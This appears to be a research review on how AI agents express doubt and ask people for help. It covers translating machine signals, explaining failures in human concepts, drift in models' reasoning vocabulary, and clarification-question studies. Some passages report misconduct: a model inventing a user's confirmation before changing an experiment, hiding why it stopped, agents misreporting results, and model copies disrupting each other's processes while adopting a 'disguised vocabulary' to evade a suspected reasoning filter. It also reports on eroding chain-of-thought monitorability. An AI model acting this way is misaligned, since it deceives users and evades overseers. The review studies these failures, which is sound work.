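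A translation that gives the listener the most accurate belief can still lead to the wrong action. In an example from the paper, one language has a name for each of three shapes, and another only has words for "few" sides and "many" sides. The listener must choose a lever based on the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate idea of the shape, but only the false translation "few" guarantees the right lever. Andreas and colleagues chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the system. If a depot judged translations only by the resulting grip, its robot might end up calling T-shirts "glass" because that word gets it the clamp.

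*Translating Neuralese* tested the method on networks that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, the speaker had to identify one of two colours, and in another, one of two bird photographs. In the third, two drivers who couldn't see each other's cars exchanged messages to avoid a collision. The table shows the paper's scores for how often a listener worked out the speaker's situation from two possibilities.

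| Game | People's own words | Network's messages, matched by belief | Network's messages, commonest phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 83% | 86% | 72% |
| Birds | 77% | 75% | 57% |
| Driving | 77% | 57% | 45% |

The translated messages worked about as well as human ones for colours and birds, but only a little better than guessing for driving. The listener in all these tests was a statistical model of a person, which agreed with real people on 77 to 83 per cent of judgements, so the scores are estimates of how people would do. When a network drove with the recorded moves and translated messages of a real player, the pair completed 67 per cent of games with either translation method and 64 per cent with phrases picked at random, so good translation apparently mattered little to finishing that game.

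### When no phrase comes close

Suppose the robot's signal picks out bags with a torn lining, which only its force sensor can detect, and that torn and intact bags are equally common. Staff who rely on the screen use each phrase equally often for both. The signal would make a listener certain that the lining is torn, while any phrase would leave the probability at 50 per cent. The distance is therefore at least ln 2, or 0.69, for every phrase.

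The method still returns a phrase, because it picks the one with the smallest distance, however large that distance is. Andreas and colleagues use the distance only to rank candidates, but a robot could also report it as a warning. Keeping the guaranteed loss below 0.1 requires a distance below 0.005. If the distance is larger, the robot could write, "The closest phrase is 'full bag', but it leaves out what I am unsure about," and call someone to the belt. This threshold is probably too strict for daily use, because the guarantee covers the worst case. Engineers could relax it after checking which translations led to the right grip.

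The warning depends on how the engineers describe the speaker's situations. If they describe each bag only by its picture, torn and intact bags count as the same situation, and "full bag" can have a distance of zero. As the robot learns, the engineers also need to update their record of when it sends each signal, as with KnowNo's calibration cases.

### Explanations in the user's vocabulary

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) starts from concepts that the user supplies. The system trains a classifier for each concept, using examples where the concept applies and examples where it doesn't. The user can then ask why the agent chose its plan over some alternative. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, someone might ask why the character jumps over a skull instead of walking left. The system answers by naming a condition that the alternative requires but the situation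 doesn't meet, in this case that there is no skull on the left.

The system finds that condition by first listing every concept, or negation of a concept, that is false where the move fails. It then uses the agent's model to try the move in many similar situations. If the move works in a situation where a listed concept is false, the move doesn't need that concept, and the system crosses it off. If the list ends up empty, the user's vocabulary lacks the concepts needed to explain the failure.

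Suppose a worker asks the parcel robot why it won't lift an overfilled bag with the cup, and the staff have given it the words "fragile", "boxed" and "heavy". The bag is none of these, so any of them could be a condition the cup needs. But the cup can lift a jumper in a padded envelope, which is also none of these, so the robot rules out all three. It can then report that none of the staff's words explains the problem, so the worker knows that she still doesn't have an explanation.

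The check depends on what the robot has tried. If it had tried the cup only on boxes, "boxed" would stay on the list, and the robot would tell the staff that it can lift only boxed parcels this way. They would have no reason to doubt it. Classifiers also make mistakes, so the full system gives each concept a probability and drops it only below a cut-off. The system identified the right condition in every test, though in one case with a probability of only 0.51, because the condition held in so many situations that seeing it again was weak evidence. The right concept was on the list in every test, so the results don't show how reliably the system notices a missing concept.

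People benefit from such explanations when the words fit. Sreedharan and colleagues had 48 students play a puzzle in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. After a failed move, some students read which condition was missing, and the others saw a picture with the important regions highlighted, always including the switch. The students who read the missing condition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw the picture.

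In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), members of the same group (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues) argue more broadly that AI systems should communicate through a layer of symbols that people already understand, whatever the systems use for their own reasoning. The alternatives are for people to learn the machine's internal representations, or for both sides to exchange raw data such as images and recorded movements, which takes people too much effort. The symbols have to come from people, because the abstractions a system develops for its own efficiency are unlikely to match human ones.

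The objection is that such a layer can hide whatever it fails to capture. A robot that may use only approved symbols will express every doubt in them, and the staff will be unable to tell a good fit from a forced one. Kambhampati and colleagues recognise a similar danger when a system interprets a person's demonstration, since it may settle for an explanation that uses concepts it already has when the person had another in mind. They suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about its interpretation, look for gaps in the vocabulary, and help the person fill them, for example by highlighting the relevant part of a scene. A dependable test for gaps would answer much of the objection, but without one a symbol layer would make unnoticed misreadings more likely.

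### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people coin new words for machine concepts instead of using familiar ones. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, researchers once found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A familiar label like that can lead people to assume that the unit tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them to check whether it does.

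Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe any concept at length with existing words, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses if we had to describe one each time. This argument for new words is strongest when the same doubt recurs. Reading a long sentence about one odd bag is easier than learning a word for it, but staff at a depot that handles forty such bags a day would soon find the word easier.

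Researchers tried to capture what Gemma, a small language model from Google, rates as a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between its best and worst answers. Gemma used rich language when prompted for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense. It refused on safety grounds when prompted for one that was "extremely not" good, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The effect on scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

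*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method more fully. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers added an embedding for one new word to Gemma and left the rest of the model unchanged. They put the word into requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer" and adjusted its numbers until Gemma gave the desired kind of answer, such as a single sentence, flattery or a wrong answer. Across seven concepts, the new words produced on average 92 per cent of the change in behaviour found in the training examples.

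Gemma could also describe some of its new words, although it had never been given descriptions of them. It described the word for wrong answers as meaning responses lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check that such descriptions were not just guesses, the researchers replaced the new word with its description in the original request and measured how much of the behaviour came back, a test they call plug-in evaluation. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model summarised from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, restored 83 per cent of the behaviour on average, compared with 25 per cent for the synonym Gemma gave most often.

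Some of the successful synonyms made no sense to people, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, fell from 37 to 4. The two models shared a meaning of "lack" that no English speaker would guess, so a check that relied on a second model would have approved the synonym.

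Depot workers would therefore have to take the model's place in the plug-in test. They could sort twenty parcels using the robot's description of its category. Engineers could then compare the result with the robot's own sorting. The long descriptions also need a test with people, because the stronger model may have picked up the behaviour from the style of Gemma's answers rather than from their explanation of the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with a new word that made Gemma use "like" more often.

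The method doesn't yet let an agent ask for help in its own terms. The model can take its new word as input but can't produce it, and people chose most of the concepts in advance. One exception, which is hard to define in words, was the concept of an answer to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent with a few examples in the prompt. People would still have to learn any new word from examples, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's puzzles.

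### What agents do when the right word is missing

Agents might not propose a new word even when they are free to. In *FLYAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents read research papers on fruit-fly genes and record what each gene does, using terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology. In one experiment, they hid some rare terms from the agents' search tool. An agent that needed a hidden term could choose an available one or write its own description.

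The researchers ran this test on a group of cooperating agents built on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. With partial credit for related terms, the agents scored 48 per cent on the 124 gene-and-term pairs with a hidden term and 55 per cent on the other 646. Much of the 48 per cent came from nearby terms, such as "heart development" in place of "adult heart development". Across 100 genes, the agents wrote only 49 descriptions. Another model matched 44 of these to terms in the full vocabulary, but only 6 of the matches were the hidden terms, and the average similarity was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

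If a test gives a nearby term a high score, it can count an unnoticed misreading as a success. "Heart development" is true of the gene, but a biologist can't tell from it that the paper was about adult flies or that the agent lacked a word. A neighbouring term at the same level of detail would be worse because it could be false.

Hiding terms does not account for all of the imprecision. Even with the whole vocabulary available, an agent recorded "sarcomere", a unit of muscle, where the experts had chosen "Z disc", a part of that unit. The hidden terms were also rare and specific, so they might have been harder even if they had been available. But an agent that knows it has settled for an approximation could easily say so, for example with the note "closest available term; the paper is narrower".

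### Sentences from internal activity

Other tools describe an agent's activations directly in sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one of them. Under these instructions, a language model acts as a careful AI researcher and writes two or three snippets of text describing activations that are inserted where a word would normally go. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and here the compressed form is ordinary text. Such a tool could describe the parcel robot's doubt about a seam without relying on the part of the robot that outputs the word "fragile".

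The descriptions can sound convincing and still be wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Natural Language Autoencoders and a related tool, Activation Oracle, can give incomplete or hallucinated descriptions. In the paper's own method, one model reconstructs the text that produced the activations, and a separate model, used without further training, answers questions about the reconstruction. A reader can then check whether the reconstruction supports the answer. But even a perfect reconstruction of the input would contain only what the network had read. It could leave out what the network had inferred, which may be what the person needs to know.

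*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether these tools report information found only in the activations. It finds that a tool may have to learn from the same kind of data as the network it inspects. A tool trained on general text might therefore convey little about seams and suction cups, and one trained on last year's robot could be out of date.

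Accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't distinguish a faithful description from a fluent guess. If most torn bags look torn, a tool that only guesses from the picture might classify 95 per cent of them correctly, so the same score for the describer wouldn't show that it does more than guess. Engineers could instead collect 100 bags that look the same on the screen, half of them with a torn lining that the force sensor has detected. Guessing from the picture would get about 50 right, so a describer that got 90 right would have to be using the robot's activations. The same test would distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

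Engineers can also swap the activations for a torn bag and a sound one while leaving the describer's other inputs unchanged. A faithful description should change with the activations. Rebuilding the activations from the text is a weaker test, because a describer and a rebuilder that train together could settle on a private code, as the speaker and listener did with Mike's hat. A better test is to show workers the descriptions and ask which grip the robot is about to choose.

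A worker at the belt who sees only one sentence can't do any of this. She also can't tell from the wording whether the sentence is a guess or a faithful report, because both can be equally fluent. The robot could show her how often similar sentences proved right when somebody opened the bag, counting only bags whose condition couldn't be seen in the picture.

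## What is seen in today's language-model agents

Language models already write software, order food and book travel for people, and they stop to ask questions as they work. Such an agent may write pages of reasoning that the user never reads, then send the user a single question about it. Developers' reports describe what the reasoning is like to read, and studies of agents at work describe the questions.

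### Notes that people can't follow

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of a language model that the company released in June as Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Other Claude models summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning and rated how surprising or worrying each one was. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. Unreadable reasoning stood out most. It appeared in a few training tasks when the model worked at length, and it contained invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis.

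The worst cases came from a card puzzle. Near the end of training, Mythos 5 would start a puzzle in ordinary language, but in most of its long attempts the language gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic published an extreme example in which hyphens and arrows join almost every word to the next, rows of skulls follow failed moves, and the German "verdammt" appears among the card symbols. With effort, a reader can make sense of some of it. "Celled" seems to mean that a card has gone into a spare space, and "dig" that the model is clearing a column to reach a card underneath. A keen solitaire player could probably recover part of the plan, because the cards are the same for both, but would only be overhearing the model and couldn't ask it what "chunk-cap" means.

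Shortly before Mythos 5 used a tool or replied to a person, it typically returned to more normal language. This helps with help requests, because it suggests that the model kept its ordinary English and that people would seldom see the jargon. But the plain wording is a translation of text that almost nobody can check, and it may omit something important. If the model were unsure whether moving two cards in a certain order would fill its spare spaces, it might ask, "Which card should I move first?" Anyone can read that question, but it leaves out the reason for asking, so a player may choose on other grounds.

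The effect was milder outside those few tasks. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with rare passages that are nearly illegible. Pilot users who tried the model before its release said that its writing was hard to follow in places and that it volunteered less explanation of what it was doing. Their comments were informal, and Anthropic notes that some of their feedback didn't match its own measurements. The findings may not apply to Anthropic's later models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a "substantial decrease" in how well an observer can monitor OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, which is a different property from readability.

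In its advice to developers, Anthropic treats dense writing as a failure to consider the reader. After many tool calls, Fable 5 can write shorthand that refers to thinking the user never saw. Anthropic suggests telling the model that shorthand is fine while it works, but that its final summary is for someone who saw none of that work. The summary should therefore use complete sentences and avoid labels the model made up while working. To keep answers short, Anthropic recommends leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, instead of compressing the text into fragments and arrows.

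Instructions like these could remove "chunk-cap" from a question, but they are unlikely to help with an ordinary word whose meaning has changed, since it doesn't look like a label that needs explaining.

### Familiar words with new meanings

Words of this kind turned up in o3, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of a part of o3's training that came before any safety training. The researchers ran saved versions of the model through five test scenarios and examined its chains of thought. In one scenario, the model keeps a log and is under pressure to falsify the entries. Early in this training, o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to whatever might be checking or scoring its work, rather than to something in the scenario's story.

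The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these words. They contrast them with "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear in garbled passages of reasoning. A reader would notice "disclaim" where it doesn't fit the sentence, and so would an automatic fluency check. But "The watchers may check the log" is a normal sentence, and in a scenario about a mine with safety inspectors it has an obvious meaning. Counting words would show that "watchers" had become more common, but not what it referred to. To find that out, someone has to compare each use with its scenario, and they will do so only if they already suspect the word.

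Suppose a screen on the depot's wall shows how many parcels each shift has moved, and everyone calls it the scoreboard. The parcel robot has come to use the same word for whatever its training rewards. It asks, "Should I lift this bag slowly, or will that hurt the scoreboard?" A worker who wants to beat the night shift tells it to hurry. Neither she nor an engineer who reads the exchange later would suspect that she had misunderstood the question.

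Evaluators at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, may have mistaken GPT-5's loose use of a name for a false belief. They observed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in a test but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The OpenAI researchers point out that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, "Redwood" came up more often than "OpenAI".

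All these words come from reasoning, and the study doesn't show o3 using "watchers" in this sense in a question to a user. A new use of a word also doesn't prove that the model's concepts changed. The model may already have had a concept of a grader and only settled on a name for it, which would be language drift without world-model drift.

### Do meanings shift by default?

Some researchers, including one who worked on the o3 study, think that meanings shift by default when training rewards only outcomes, because such training gives a model no reason to keep using words in their usual sense. Their best evidence is the order of events in o3. The meanings had already shifted during the training for capabilities, which rewarded outcomes. The long repetitions of words like "disclaim" and "illusions" seem to have come mostly from the safety training that followed, in which the model learned from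 examples of reasoning.

They also point to the prover-verifier experiments and to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed languages. DeepSeek corrected this partly with readable examples. These researchers don't accept the clear English of many Claude models as a counterexample. Anthropic's training put direct pressure on the reasoning of some earlier models, and later models learned from reasoning that the earlier ones had written, so their clarity can't show what happens without such pressure.

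The pseudonymous writers 1a3orn and nostalgebraist think that this strange reasoning is largely specific to OpenAI's models. Nostalgebraist has read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other families and found none nearly as strange as o3's, although some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If training on outcomes were enough to make reasoning strange, more of it should have made these models stranger. Nostalgebraist suspects that the starting point matters more, and that a model first trained on clear examples of reasoning tends to keep reasoning clearly. 1a3orn adds that OpenAI may have trained its later models on o3's reasoning. If so, the later models picked up their odd words from o3 and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

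1a3orn also tested whether abbreviated reasoning is the beginning of a private code. DeepSeek V3.2 was trained with a penalty for length. As it worked through puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it gradually dropped verbs and spaces, used a few Chinese words, and shortened the names, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish". Shortened names can take more tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. "Dog" is one token, whereas "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the names were written out.

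The occasional Chinese in such models' reasoning also contained typing errors. One phrase used a wrong character that is pronounced the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by sound. A code developed for efficiency would not include longer abbreviations or other people's typos. 1a3orn concludes that the models were imitating hurried human notes from their training text.

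This is good evidence against a new private language in the models that 1a3orn examined, but weaker evidence about shifted meanings. Both writers judged the reasoning mainly by whether it looked strange, and a word like "watchers" looks ordinary even when its meaning has shifted. Other models' readable English could contain similar words that nobody has checked. 1a3orn wouldn't be surprised if models gave such words slightly more formal meanings, but regards this as new jargon, well short of a new language. Unrecognised jargon is still enough to cause a mistake when a person answers an agent's question.

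Mythos 5's notes on the card puzzle are evidence against the claim that only OpenAI's models write this strangely, although they come from the most extreme of Anthropic's training tasks. Models may also change their vocabulary for reasons other than gradual drift. Anthropic describes an incident in which copies of Mythos 5 that were accidentally sharing a workspace kept shutting down one another's processes. Some copies wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and they adopted what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

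Nostalgebraist fairly objects that if supporters of the default view can attribute every case of readable reasoning to undisclosed training, it is unclear what observation could prove them wrong. Training that acts directly on a model's reasoning doesn't reliably make it clearer, since safety training of this kind seems to have added the gibberish to o3's reasoning.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would start several families of models on clear examples of reasoning, then reward only final answers and save copies during training. Other runs would start with strange examples or add a reward for clarity. Readers who didn't know which copy had written a passage would record what each common noun on a fixed list referred to. If meanings shifted in most families despite a clear start, the default view would be right. If they shifted only after a strange start, nostalgebraist's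 explanation would be more plausible. Sullivan and Koller's runs on small models come closest to this experiment, but their readers could guess a model's answer correctly even if some words had changed meaning. Developers could also help by disclosing which models they had trained on reasoning text.

For now, the OpenAI study documents shifted meanings during the training of one model. It is reasonable to suspect that other models trained for outcomes have them too, and reasoning that reads well does not rule this out.

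### How often a coding agent asks, and why

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software for its users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined its use between late 2025 and early 2026. A turn was measured from when Claude Code started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand rose from less than 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes by early January. A user who receives a question after 45 minutes has missed much of what led to it.

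In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent.

Anthropic takes the increase in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. How often an agent asks also depends on the product and its instructions. Claude Code has a planning mode that may lead Claude to ask more questions, while Anthropic's advice on Fable 5 includes an instruction to act as soon as the model has enough information. An agent given that instruction might ask fewer questions without being more certain.

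The researchers had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The five commonest account for 92 per cent of the stops.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

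Some of these requests are easier to misread than others. A user will rarely misunderstand a request for a password, and a wrong password usually fails at once. A choice between approaches is riskier, because the user can pick one without knowing how they differ, and the agent can carry out whichever they pick. A user can also approve something they have misunderstood, since approval takes only one word. Choices and approvals make up 46 per cent of the stops, and in both cases the agent can get a usable reply from someone who has misunderstood the request.

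The user may catch the mistake later by watching what the agent does with the answer. When people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason (32 per cent) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some of those interruptions may have cleared up a misread question, while others supplied a fact that the agent should have asked for. Researchers could separate the two by counting the interruptions that come soon after the user answers a question and contradict that answer. But this would miss cases where the user wasn't watching. Newer users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent.

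Claude inferred these reasons from the text of the sessions, which Anthropic's privacy rules barred the researchers from reading themselves. An agent's text may not contain its real reason for stopping. In tests of the later Mythos 5, Anthropic found cases where the model stopped a task early and didn't mention to the user the fatigue or shrinking text allowance that its internal activity pointed to. A user who read the model's message in such a case would look for a problem in the task.

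Agents also don't always ask when something is missing. In its training transcripts, Mythos 5 sometimes made up missing inputs, or reinterpreted a problem that seemed to contain a typo, without pointing out the discrepancy. In one case during monitored use, it made up a user message confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. Anthropic found fabrications with possible consequences for security in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. Fabrications don't appear in a count of the agent's questions, because the agent fills in the answer itself.

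### Questions about what the user has already said

Records from Claude Code show why an agent asked a question but not whether it was worth asking. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined this with web-browsing agents on 74 tasks, such as ordering food, sending an email or comparing products. Each task had a list of checkable requirements. A language model played the user as one of 44 characters, who differed in age, education, income and other traits. It saw the full instruction, rewrote it in the character's words and answered the agent's questions. The agent saw only this conversation. The study tested nine models as the agent, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

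The agents met 69 per cent of the requirements when they received the original instruction and 44 per cent when a character made the request. Missing information explains only part of the gap. Of the 1,230 attempts that scored lower than the same agent had with the original instruction, 17 per cent lost points solely on requirements that the user never mentioned. In 60 per cent, the agent attempted what the user asked for but got some of it wrong.

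The agents asked 609 questions. Of these, 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated, and 23 per cent were unrelated to any requirement.

The first figure is less bad than it looks. In a sample that people also checked, the automatic judge found that users had raised about 83 per cent of the requirements at some point in the conversation, so agents had fewer omissions than stated requirements to ask about. Repeating a stated requirement can also be useful. When users had asked to review something before it went out, agents asked a question in 78 per cent of the attempts at tasks that change a website, mostly to confirm. This fits Clark and Brennan's account of speakers looking for evidence of understanding before going on.

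The models differed greatly in how often they asked and in what they asked about. On tasks that change a website, GPT-6 Astra asked something in 53 per cent of its attempts with a character, and Grok 4.6 in 3 per cent. A model that asks more doesn't necessarily find out more, if we measure that by its questions about omissions. Astra asked 158 questions, of which about 24 (15 per cent) were about an omission. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked only 65, but about 27 of them (42 per cent) were.

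Finding an omission didn't guarantee success either. On tasks that involved looking for information, agents that asked about an omitted requirement went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases (30 per cent), compared with 61 per cent when the instruction had stated the same requirements from the start. On tasks that involved changing a website, agents that asked met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases (70 per cent).

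These questions should not be blamed on drift. Li and colleagues didn't examine the agents' concepts, and the tasks involved ordinary things such as restaurants and gyms, which a language model is likely to categorise much as its users do. An agent that asks about something the user has already said may simply have lost track of the conversation, been trained to favour confirmation, or been unable to tell what was missing. To show that drift was responsible, researchers would need to find that an agent's questions got worse as its categories moved away from people's, while its memory and its habits of asking stayed the same.

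Li and colleagues also tried two ways of helping GPT-6 Astra. In one, they showed it the character's profile. It wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for older users, but met slightly fewer requirements on information tasks and did not clearly improve on the others. In the other, they required it to ask at least one question before acting. The share of attempts with a question rose from 38 to 100 per cent, while the share of requirements it met went from 43 to 42 per cent, a difference that could be chance. On tasks that change a website, its score fell from 58 to 47 per cent when it was given the original instructions, which needed no clarification.

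The main cause of that drop was the simulated user. Five attempts that had succeeded now failed because the user answered the unnecessary question with a condition that wasn't in the instruction, and the agent followed it. In the main experiment too, the simulated user added details that weren't in the task in 78 per cent of its answers, and contradicted the task in 9 per cent. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four characters named 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed, while an attempt with the original instruction and no question succeeded. The agent's question was clear, so a low score after a question doesn't show that anyone misunderstood it.

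A high score is equally poor evidence that a person would have understood the agent's questions. The user and the agent in these tests are both language models, which may share odd meanings, as Gemma and Gemini did with "lack". The simulated user had also read the full instruction, so it could often work out what a vague question was about. A real user knows what they want but may never have thought about the detail the agent is stuck on.

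Researchers also cannot infer understanding from a user's apparent satisfaction. Among failed tasks that involved changing a website, the simulated users judged 56 per cent done based on the agent's final message, but 27 per cent after seeing what had changed on the site. In some of these cases the agent had stopped because the user asked it to, but in others it had misreported the result.

Li and colleagues had two people check the automatic judgements on 990 of the agents' attempts. These two recorded whether the user had raised each requirement, whether the agent had acted on it and met it, and how satisfied they thought the user would be. Li and colleagues did not ask them to write down what they thought any of the agents' questions meant.
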